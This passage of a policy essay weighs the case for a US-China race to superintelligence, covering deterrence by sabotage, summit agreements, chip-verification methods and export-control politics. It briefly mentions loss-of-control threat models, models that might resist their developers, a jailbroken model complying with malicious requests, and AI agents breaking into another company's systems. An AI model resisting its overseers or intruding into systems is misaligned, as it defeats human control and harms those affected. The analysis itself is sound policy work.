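The plan assumes that the American government would want to use its lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt this, because the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intended. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found Aschenbrenner more convincing about computing and energy than about political coalitions. Aschenbrenner had expected the government to treat AI as a matter of national security, but commercial deals and looser export controls have run counter to that expectation.

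Anthropic has some evidence that it would be dangerous to let Chinese developers lead. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. When government testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are a good reason to worry about misuse, but they are weaker evidence about loss of control, because a model that refuses to help a terrorist might still resist its own developers.

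### The trap in wanting to win

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the beliefs that make superintelligence seem worth racing for also make the race self-defeating. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage.
2. Governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.
3. A rival would therefore see an American project as a threat to its survival, and would have reason to attack it or steal from it.
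4. Losing control of a system that could defeat every army would be fatal, and the conditions that make such a system possible also make losing control more likely.
5. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have enormous power over their own country.

Anyone who wants to race for dominance has to accept the first two claims, because there is no decisive prize without the first and China would not be racing for it without the second.

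The third claim has three possible exceptions. China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to beat. The Americans might hide their progress, but satellites can detect large data centers being built. Or China might hold back from attacking because it expected to win, but then the race would be close, with no spare time for safety. China will also keep up if it can steal American models, but security good enough to prevent the theft gives it more reason to attack.

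The fourth claim depends on how a country would gain the advantage. If AI improved gradually, rivals would have time to copy it or interfere, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in ability. But control methods that worked before the jump might fail after it, and developers would have little time to invent new ones. Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is more likely if superintelligence brings a decisive advantage than if it does not, but they don't estimate the probability.

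Winning the race might not protect democracy in the United States. A company, a project leader or part of the security services could use superintelligence to stage a coup. A government in a race would also want secrecy, which would make it hard for Congress, the courts and the public to watch the people in charge. A defender of racing could reply that American institutions, even under strain, would restrain such people better than the Communist Party would. That is plausible, but the risk to democracy at home still makes an American victory less valuable than officials' speeches suggest.

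The prediction of war is the weakest part. The United States had an early monopoly on nuclear weapons but did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it. In the early 1960s it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but did not attack then either. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless activity, especially if leaders regarded superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way, but by then the trailing country would have little time to decide.

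Someone who wants the United States to lead in AI sales, or to find software flaws before China does, can escape the trap by denying that superintelligence would bring domination. That person can then no longer claim that the country's survival depends on coming first. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

### Why rivals might sabotage the leader

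*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts sabotage rather than all-out war. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Wang now heads AI at Meta, and Schmidt had warned since 2017 that China would overtake the United States in AI. The paper rejects the position that, because China might win, the government should not even require safety tests, calling it "neither a credible nor a coherent strategy".

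Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country close to superintelligence would threaten its rivals whether it kept control of the system or lost it. Rivals would therefore try to stop it. They might begin by spying and secretly corrupting the training process, then move on to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and finally fire missiles at data centers. Each country would expect this and hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war.

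A country could try to protect its data centers by burying them. "Superintelligence Strategy" estimates that this could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in. The paper criticizes the 2024 commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project on these grounds, though the commission did not recommend the desert compound that the paper describes.

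If they are right, hurrying would do little to secure dominance, because the leader would face more sabotage as it got closer. The United States could still compete under their plan, which calls for it to make more chips at home, adopt AI in its armed forces and keep advanced chips away from terrorists.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some merit in deterrence but doubt it would last. Bombing a data center does not erase better algorithms, and developers may eventually be able to train dangerous systems on smaller computers in many places. AI could also make companies much harder to hack. If sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, missiles would be the only threat left. A government that wrongly believed its rival was training superintelligence in a particular building might then start a nuclear war.

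Deterrence also works only if both governments believe in it. President Trump, who calls the danger a hoax, may not expect China to attack an American company over a training run. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney expressed their doubts about deterrence in a 2025 reply, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues brought many of these arguments together in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The three risks are defeat, war and loss of control. They argue that a mistake could lead to war, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could each think they were stronger, and one might not know the other had already hacked its forces. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

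They also explain that, for Aschenbrenner's plan to work, China would first have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking. After winning, the United States would have to frighten the Chinese government into accepting its safety rules, or disarm and overthrow that government with acceptable losses. Aschenbrenner in effect replies that the alternative, a treaty, is worse. He thinks a treaty would be extremely unstable in a tight race, because either side could break it and reach superintelligence first.

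Fearon objects to the third risk, asking how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a danger can be hard to imagine without being unlikely, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't show how likely the danger is. Their paper also gives little independent support to *Against racing to AGI*, because two of its three authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, wrote that paper too.

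### If losing control is fatal whoever builds it

If a superintelligence that escaped human control would kill everyone, whether Americans or Chinese had built it, winning the race would be worth something only if the winner kept control of the system.

In Katzke and Futerman's example, US officials see a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops, and a 10 percent chance of losing control if the United States goes ahead. They consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction, so the United States might still choose to build superintelligence because that looks like the smaller risk.

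The result changes if they think Chinese domination would be less bad than extinction. Let d be how bad it would be, as a fraction of extinction, and suppose China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control. Building has an expected cost of 0.1, and stopping has an expected cost of

0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9d).

Building is better only if d is greater than about 0.44, which means the officials would have to consider Chinese domination nearly half as bad as everyone dying.

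If China were certain to build superintelligence, the 0.2 would become 1, and building first would be better for any d above zero. With d at 0.1, the United States could accept up to a 19 percent chance of losing control before coming second became the better choice. The remaining case for being first rests on this scenario, and it is strongest if Chinese developers are also less careful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they think no rival is certain to do so.

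The calculation also assumes that an American success would stop China from building its own system. Unless the United States gained a decisive strategic advantage, China could build one later, with its own 10 percent chance of disaster. The chance that at least one country lost control would then be 19 percent, and the United States would have gained only a head start. To remove the second risk, the winner would have to prevent others from building unsafe systems or help them build safer ones. Helping may not require dominance. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

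The acceptable risk depends heavily on d. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control. Arthur Compton, a leading physicist on the Manhattan Project, said by contrast that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity with an atomic bomb, and he set the limit for that risk at three in a million. Taken literally, that limit implies he considered extinction more than 300,000 times as bad as Nazi rule. Few officials would be that strict, but the 10 percent risk in Katzke and Futerman's example is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

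If losing control of the AI were certain, even an official who thought Chinese domination as bad as extinction would gain nothing by building it first. A lead would then be useful only for giving officials time to persuade China to stop as well.

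## Whether China and the United States could hold back together

Premise 4 is that China would not accept the same limits as the United States, so restraint could only be unilateral. People who say this may mean that China does not want limits, that it would cheat on them, or that nobody could detect the cheating. A Chinese refusal would prevent an agreement, but an agreement can survive a partner tempted to cheat if the other side would detect the cheating soon enough to respond. A defender of premise 4 therefore has to show either that China would refuse any limit worth having, or that it would cheat and not be caught in time. With an American lead of three to seven months, half a year of undetected cheating might be enough to defeat an agreement.

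### What companies and senators proposed

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. These tools would make it possible to slow down, whether or not anyone decided to. By mid-September nearly 1,400 people had signed, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a discussion between two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment.

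Dario Amodei borrowed the letter's phrase for his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which set out three steps. Anthropic took the first immediately and on its own, agreeing to let outside evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access so that they could report incidents and check whether it kept its safety promises. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

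The second step requires companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Such agreements between competitors may break antitrust law, so he thinks some of them would need the government's support. In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and each side can verify what the other does.

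In his November essay, Amodei called a pause in training models infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported in December that he would support a pause only as a verifiable global freeze that included China. The steps he has taken alone, the evaluators and some delays of a few weeks, give up little of the American lead. He would take steps that could sacrifice most of it only if China did the same.

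Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Altman and Musk responded favorably to the essay. Hassabis did too. But in mid-September Leicht had seen little substantive discussion from the other companies, which had not yet decided whether to measure the pace by what models can do, by computing power or by how a company divides its resources. Some developers had not joined, and he thought a single major defector would leave almost as much risk as before. Karpf objected that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and doubted that the industry should police itself.

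On 23 September, the day before Xi Jinping's meeting with President Trump in Washington, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on the development, testing and use of frontier models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes their letter, in which they sought talks on testing standards, human control of autonomous systems, and "technological verification" that each side was keeping its word. Reversing the usual argument about competition, the senators wrote that protecting American leadership in AI would require international cooperation. They did not propose slowing AI development.

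### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. On 9 September, before the Washington summit, China's commerce ministry mentioned a government dialogue on AI that the two had agreed to hold, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The idea therefore probably dates from the Beijing meeting or the contacts that followed it.

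After the Washington summit of 23 to 25 September, each government published its own list of results. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for "SI incidents". Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about AI that far exceeds human abilities. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) refers to an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House also promised the next exchange "by" November, while Beijing promised it "in" November, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

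The two lists match in substance. They commit the governments to talking but don't limit what a developer may build. According to Xinhua, the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

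If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese bank, much as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, a quick message through the incident channel might persuade Beijing that it was an accident and not an attack. But it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A government embarrassed by an accident could decide that it was not serious enough to report.

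The two leaders also spoke differently about limits on AI. At the White House Xi said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Earlier that day Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. On 26 September he rejected combining the two countries' AI efforts. His administration had already opposed global rules in 2025. In February it refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China signed, and in September it told the UN Security Council that it rejected any attempt by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

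The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent did not say what counts as major, or how either side would know whether a human had really made the decision. The agreement covers only how armed forces use AI, so a company could build superintelligence without breaking it. In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said American developers had to keep their lead. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December, at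 the G20 summit in Miami.

### Whether China wants limits

Beijing's first response to Amodei was hostile. On 14 September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called his essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026).

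Some reports make the reply sound harsher than it was. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) presents a commerce ministry statement about American "technological hegemony" as an answer to the essay. The ministry had issued that statement on 9 September, three days before Amodei published, in response to American claims that Chinese companies were copying the abilities of American models on an industrial scale. In it, the ministry also said that China was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" about AI risks.

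Singer reads the foreign ministry's answer as a rejection of any slowdown, but he thinks Beijing may change its mind when Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Some senior officials are already worried. The head of the Ministry of State Security recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, and the Party's theory journal warned in November that AI could threaten human survival. These statements don't commit China to anything, though, and a security minister may be thinking mainly of threats to the Party.

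Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, makes a stronger case that China would refuse. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, he argues that both governments care about AI risk but care more about leading. He puts the American lead at six months to a year and says China still believes it can overtake the United States. According to McGuire, rivals have limited strategically critical weapons only when they were equal or when one of them had concluded it could not win, and neither condition holds now.

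China's record on nuclear weapons supports him. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, write that China has refused to negotiate limits on its arsenal while the American and Russian arsenals were far larger, and that it is on course for 1,500 warheads by 2035. They add that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, has expired, leaving the world without enforceable limits for the first time since the 1970s.

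Whether China would accept a limit on AI probably depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the United States is six months ahead. If both countries agreed not to build anything more capable than today's best American model, China would catch up in six months, so Washington has reason to refuse. If both agreed instead to wait 60 days after each new model, they would slow down together and China would stay behind. Beijing has reason to reject that deal, and Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, think China will never agree to one that keeps it permanently in second place.

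Other measures would not change the ranking. Both countries could report accidents, compare testing methods, or help each other keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Gewirtz and Sheehan write in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026) that the two countries are not ready to slow down but still have plenty to discuss. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

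China would probably refuse a slowdown that kept it behind the United States. Whether it would refuse every limit is much less clear, because Washington has not publicly offered it one. Trump has refused limits more plainly than Xi has, and an American official who cites Chinese refusal as the reason for avoiding them is guessing how China would respond.

### Whether China would cheat

In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. Security researchers saw fewer such attacks from China for a time, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing it of breaking the promise. This is a fair reason for distrust, but it is also what one would expect of an agreement with no means of checking compliance. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspections either, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme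 to make them after signing it.

Beijing also has doubts. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, both times after a change of president, so a Chinese official might reasonably ask whether an AI agreement signed by one administration would bind the next.

How much either side would want to cheat depends on how much it fears the technology. If both governments fear it enough, each will prefer to hold back as long as the other does, which game theorists call an assurance game. A government that thinks the danger is invented will cheat whenever it expects to get away with it. A company in Shenzhen or San Francisco could also hide a project from its own regulators, so even two sincere governments would need a way to check compliance.

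### How compliance could be checked

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, and very few factories can make the best ones. Inspectors could therefore start by recording each chip as it left the factory and which data center received it, then visit later to check that it was still there. This system would miss any chip that was never recorded. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, a range wide enough to show how poorly outsiders can currently count them. China also makes its own chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories.

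Large data centers are hard to hide. A site with 100,000 chips, each using about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, needs 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellite images can show the power lines and cooling equipment, but not whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. To check that, somebody has to go inside or install a device that records what the chips do.

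In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described how such monitoring could work. Each chip would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run. An inspector would then pick some chips at random, use the record to repeat short stretches of the training, and check that the results matched the fingerprints.

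The inspector would not need to examine many chips. If a forbidden run uses a fraction f of a country's registered chips, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If the run uses 1 percent of the country's chips, an inspector who samples 300 of them has a 95 percent chance of finding it, whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or ten million. If the run uses only one chip in 10,000, the inspector needs to sample about 30,000 for the same chance.

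A small hidden site would be the hardest to catch. Suppose an agreement bans any training run that uses more computing than 100,000 chips can do in 100 days. A secret site with 5,000 unregistered chips would need 2,000 days, or more than five years, to reach that limit. But developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. If they cut the requirement by two thirds each year, then after two years the site could train an equally good model in about 220 days. The inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit, which would bring more and more ordinary computing under the ban.

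Mauricio Baker and colleagues reviewed verification methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) and found that states could eventually rely on six largely independent layers of checks, including security features built into chips, separate devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. But many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against determined attempts to cheat. In September 2026 Singer said the science of verification was still in its early stages and that it was not clear what was technically possible.

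Amodei's proposed waiting period before a new model helps build the next one would be harder to check than a ban on large training runs. A device on a chip could record that the model was running, but its records would not easily show whether the model was improving its successor or fixing a customer's website. An evaluator with an employee's access could find out by reading internal messages and logs. Anthropic can invite such evaluators in, but the Chinese government would probably regard foreign evaluators at DeepSeek as spies, and the US government would think the same of Chinese evaluators at OpenAI.

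With inspections and the right devices, each side could probably catch a large violation. Neither could yet rely on catching a small one, or on enforcing a rule about how companies use their models internally. These limits are a good reason not to sign an ambitious agreement now, but not to reject the July letter's request for research into better monitoring, since that research would not delay any American model.

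### The missile treaty of 1987

The best precedent for intrusive checking is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their countries' ground-launched missiles of a certain range. The Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to McGuire, who calls it the first major arms-control treaty with binding and intrusive verification. Until then, each side had relied almost entirely on its own satellites and spies. Under the treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

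The Soviet Union refused inspections of this kind for decades before Gorbachev accepted them, so a secretive government can change its position. Gorbachev did so because he had concluded that his country could not afford to continue the arms race. Xi has shown no sign of reaching a similar conclusion about AI. McGuire therefore wants Washington to convince China that it cannot catch up, which would give China a reason to make a deal early.

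Missiles were also easier to check than AI. A missile is a large object that inspectors can count and watch being cut up, and under a complete ban, finding even one proves cheating. A thief or a cheat can copy an AI model onto a few drives, and since nobody is proposing to ban AI completely, finding a model would not in itself prove cheating.

Russia later violated the treaty. Inspections had ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but American intelligence still detected the violation, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile. Five years of complaints did not get Russia to reverse course, and the United States withdrew in 2019. A country only a few months ahead in AI could lose its lead if it spent that long complaining about a violation.

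McGuire's historical rule, that a country still hoping to win will not accept limits, may be too strict for AI. It is based on a small number of treaties about weapons that each side feared mainly in the other's hands. A government that feared losing control of its own AI would gain some safety from a slowdown even if it remained second. Beijing would then have a motive to accept limits that Moscow mostly lacked, provided China's leaders come to believe in the danger.

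### Whether chip controls and cooperation conflict

Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping advanced chips and chip-making equipment out of its hands. He predicted that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", which Global Times criticized in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Experts quoted by the newspaper called his position contradictory, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic was protecting itself from cheap Chinese competitors. If the United States wants China's help with safety while denying it computing power, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

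Pressure can be combined with negotiation, as the INF Treaty shows. In 1979 the NATO allies decided to put new American missiles in Europe while offering talks to limit them. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the missiles began to arrive in 1983, returned in 1985 and signed the treaty in 1987. But NATO was willing to give up its missiles in return. Amodei wants to keep export controls in place during the talks, so under his plan China would accept a slower pace and still go without the chips, which a Chinese leader could fairly describe as agreeing to lose.

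Goldstein and Salib would use the threat of throttling China to get a deal that binds both countries. Their plan is closer to what NATO did, because a threat works in bargaining only if the other side can make it go away. It would also force American officials to decide whether they want the controls for safety or for a permanent lead. Time is a problem for any such plan, since NATO waited eight years for its treaty and the danger Amodei described in September was six to twelve months away.

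Chip controls also affect verification. They limit the number of advanced chips in China, which leaves fewer for inspectors to track. But they also encourage China to make its own, and the United States can't build monitoring features into a Chinese chip without Beijing's consent. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to develop its own.

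The controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. The Commerce Department tightened them on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and Bessent still returned with the agreement on military AI. But that agreement required neither country to weaken its position in the AI race, so it doesn't show that China would accept limits on training while the controls remained.

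## Whether China is the real reason

An official can give one reason for opposing safety rules and act on another. A senator who cites China may be influenced more by a trade deal, a donor or a general dislike of regulation, and may not know which matters most. Such motives would not refute the argument. A chip salesman who says a year-long American pause would let China overtake the United States has a financial interest in saying so, but may still be right. The claim should be tested against the evidence for the four premises.

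Motives matter because they affect what could change the policy. Officials who are really worried about China should become more willing to address catastrophic risk if the American lead grows or Beijing accepts limits that inspectors can check, while officials with other motives would find a new objection. Nobody can observe a motive directly, but it helps to ask whether people who cite China support other ways of slowing China down, what they stand to gain, and whether the argument has changed any decisions.

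### Selling chips to a rival

Chip exports are a good way to check whether officials are consistent. Someone who thinks a two-week safety test could lose the race with China should be very reluctant to sell China chips.

The Trump administration has gone back and forth on selling advanced AI chips to China. In April 2025 it halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier limits. It allowed them again in July and then announced that it would take 15 percent of the revenue, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On 8 December Trump approved sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Hours earlier, the Justice Department had stressed that such chips must not reach China, saying that the country that controls them "will control AI technology", according to a congressional letter published by the Office of Rep.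 Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat. Three days after approving the sales, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order described the United States as in a race with its adversaries.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's press release of 19 November, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), reports that companies asked to send China 3.4 million AI chips and that the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000. These figures cover December 2025 to May 2026, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), which lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. All three companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes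 that some approved buyers were added to the list only after getting their licences. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

Far fewer chips seem to have reached China than the US approved, mainly because Beijing kept the rest out. The chips are listed in US records as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Beijing let in the first deliveries in August under its own import licences, as James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally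 reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in its third quarter before it stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

Scott Alexander's scale, on which ten times the computing power is worth one to two years, also works for chip sales. Sales that raised China's computing power by 10 percent would shorten the American lead by

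log(1.1) ÷ log(10) × (1 to 2 years) ≈ 15 to 30 days.

That is about five times the three to six days he implied for SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The 10 percent is only an illustration, but 879,000 chips would probably have added more.

### The case for making China dependent

The administration says that selling chips to China is a way of competing with it. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and software that work together, while America kept its best products for itself (Rabello (2025), in *Lutnick*). The same day David Sacks argued that the sales would take business away from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). Lost sales would leave Huawei less money to improve its chips,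 and programmers who have learned Nvidia's software are slow to switch. Washington could also cut off the supply later, once Chinese customers depend on it.

Officials may also have believed that a ban would deny China little. In December 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) cited a report that White House officials had found a Huawei system as good as a similar one built with Nvidia's best chips. The committee replied that Huawei does this by linking ever larger numbers of weaker chips. In July the committee had written that even Nvidia's H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese chipmakers could produce (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

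The administration limited the sales. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, called the H200 "suboptimal" and said that exports could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips still could not be sold to China. The Commerce Department approved only about a quarter of the chips companies asked to sell, and in November 2026 it tightened its controls again. In Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), a White House spokesman said that Trump had introduced "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history."

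Beijing seems to have taken the risk of depending on American chips seriously. Within a week of the H200 decision, Sacks said that China had worked out the American strategy and was rejecting the chips in favor of its own, and that he was no longer sure the strategy would work (Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025)). So his theory was probably more than an excuse for Nvidia's profits. But a country determined to make its own chips can buy American ones until it no longer needs them.

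So it is too simple to call the administration hypocritical, but its policies on chip sales and safety rules do assume different ideas of winning. It talks about customers when it sells chips and about a decisive victory when it resists safety rules. In a long contest for customers, selling chips makes sense, but a short safety test would matter little. In a race to superintelligence, even a two-week delay might matter, but selling chips would be reckless.

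It has also shown that it doesn't object to all testing. Under the January 2026 rule, exporters must have an independent laboratory in the United States test the H200's performance and security before they can sell it to China, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Officials left outside testing of frontier models voluntary. Testing a chip is much easier than finding out whether a frontier model is dangerous, but the chip rule shows that they don't oppose every delay.

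Many China hawks in Congress pass the test more easily. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that if Nvidia sold freely to China, the Communist Party "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race" (Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026)). A week later his committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict such exports. Sacks opposed the bill and endorsed a post saying it would handicap Trump in positioning the country against China (Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026)). He and Mast both appealed to the rivalry with China but reached opposite conclusions about the bill.

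Scissors and Wong (2026) side with Mast in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute. They write that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits.

### What companies have used the argument for

Companies have cited China to ask for different things. Sam Altman reportedly asked intelligence officials for public money in 2017. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators about China in 2018, when he was in trouble over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Two years earlier, according to Transformer, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. Andreessen Horowitz, which paid for the website against California's SB 1047 in 2024, invests in AI companies.

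Alexandr Wang bought a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". At the time, Wang ran Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training models and had won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, the company mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one for looser copyright limits on training data.

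Of these five cases, only the campaign against SB 1047 and OpenAI's complaint about state laws had much to do with rules on catastrophic risk. Using one rival to justify public subsidies, weaker privacy rules and the free use of other people's books is suspicious. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer. But a real rival can be a good reason for several policies at once. During the Cold War, when the Soviet Union was a real rival, American politicians cited defence when they paid for motorways and science teaching.

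Someone can also promote the race with China without concluding that AI catastrophic risk should be set aside. Two months after his advertisement, Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which defends safety tests.

A company's motives are easiest to judge when its profits conflict with the goal of competing with China, as they do for companies that want to sell chips there. In December 2025, Jensen Huang of Nvidia attacked proposed state AI laws and said the United States should sell its most advanced chips around the world to keep foreign developers dependent on American hardware (Webull's *Nvidia CEO Huang Blasts Proposed State AI Laws Moments After Trump Meeting*). Sacks has objected to export licensing and safety approvals on much the same grounds, that they cause delay. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, a commentary against one of the chip bills,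 quotes him calling excessive bureaucratic delays "a gift for Huawei".

In 2025 the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, backed Senator Cruz's attempt to discourage state AI laws, saying that America could not take its lead in the global AI race for granted. The Republican senator Tom Cotton wanted advanced chips to carry location tracking, which would make smuggling to China easier to detect, but in September 2026 the council led a campaign to keep his bill out of the annual defence bill. Roll Call reports that industry groups said this and similar bills would hand AI supremacy to competitors.

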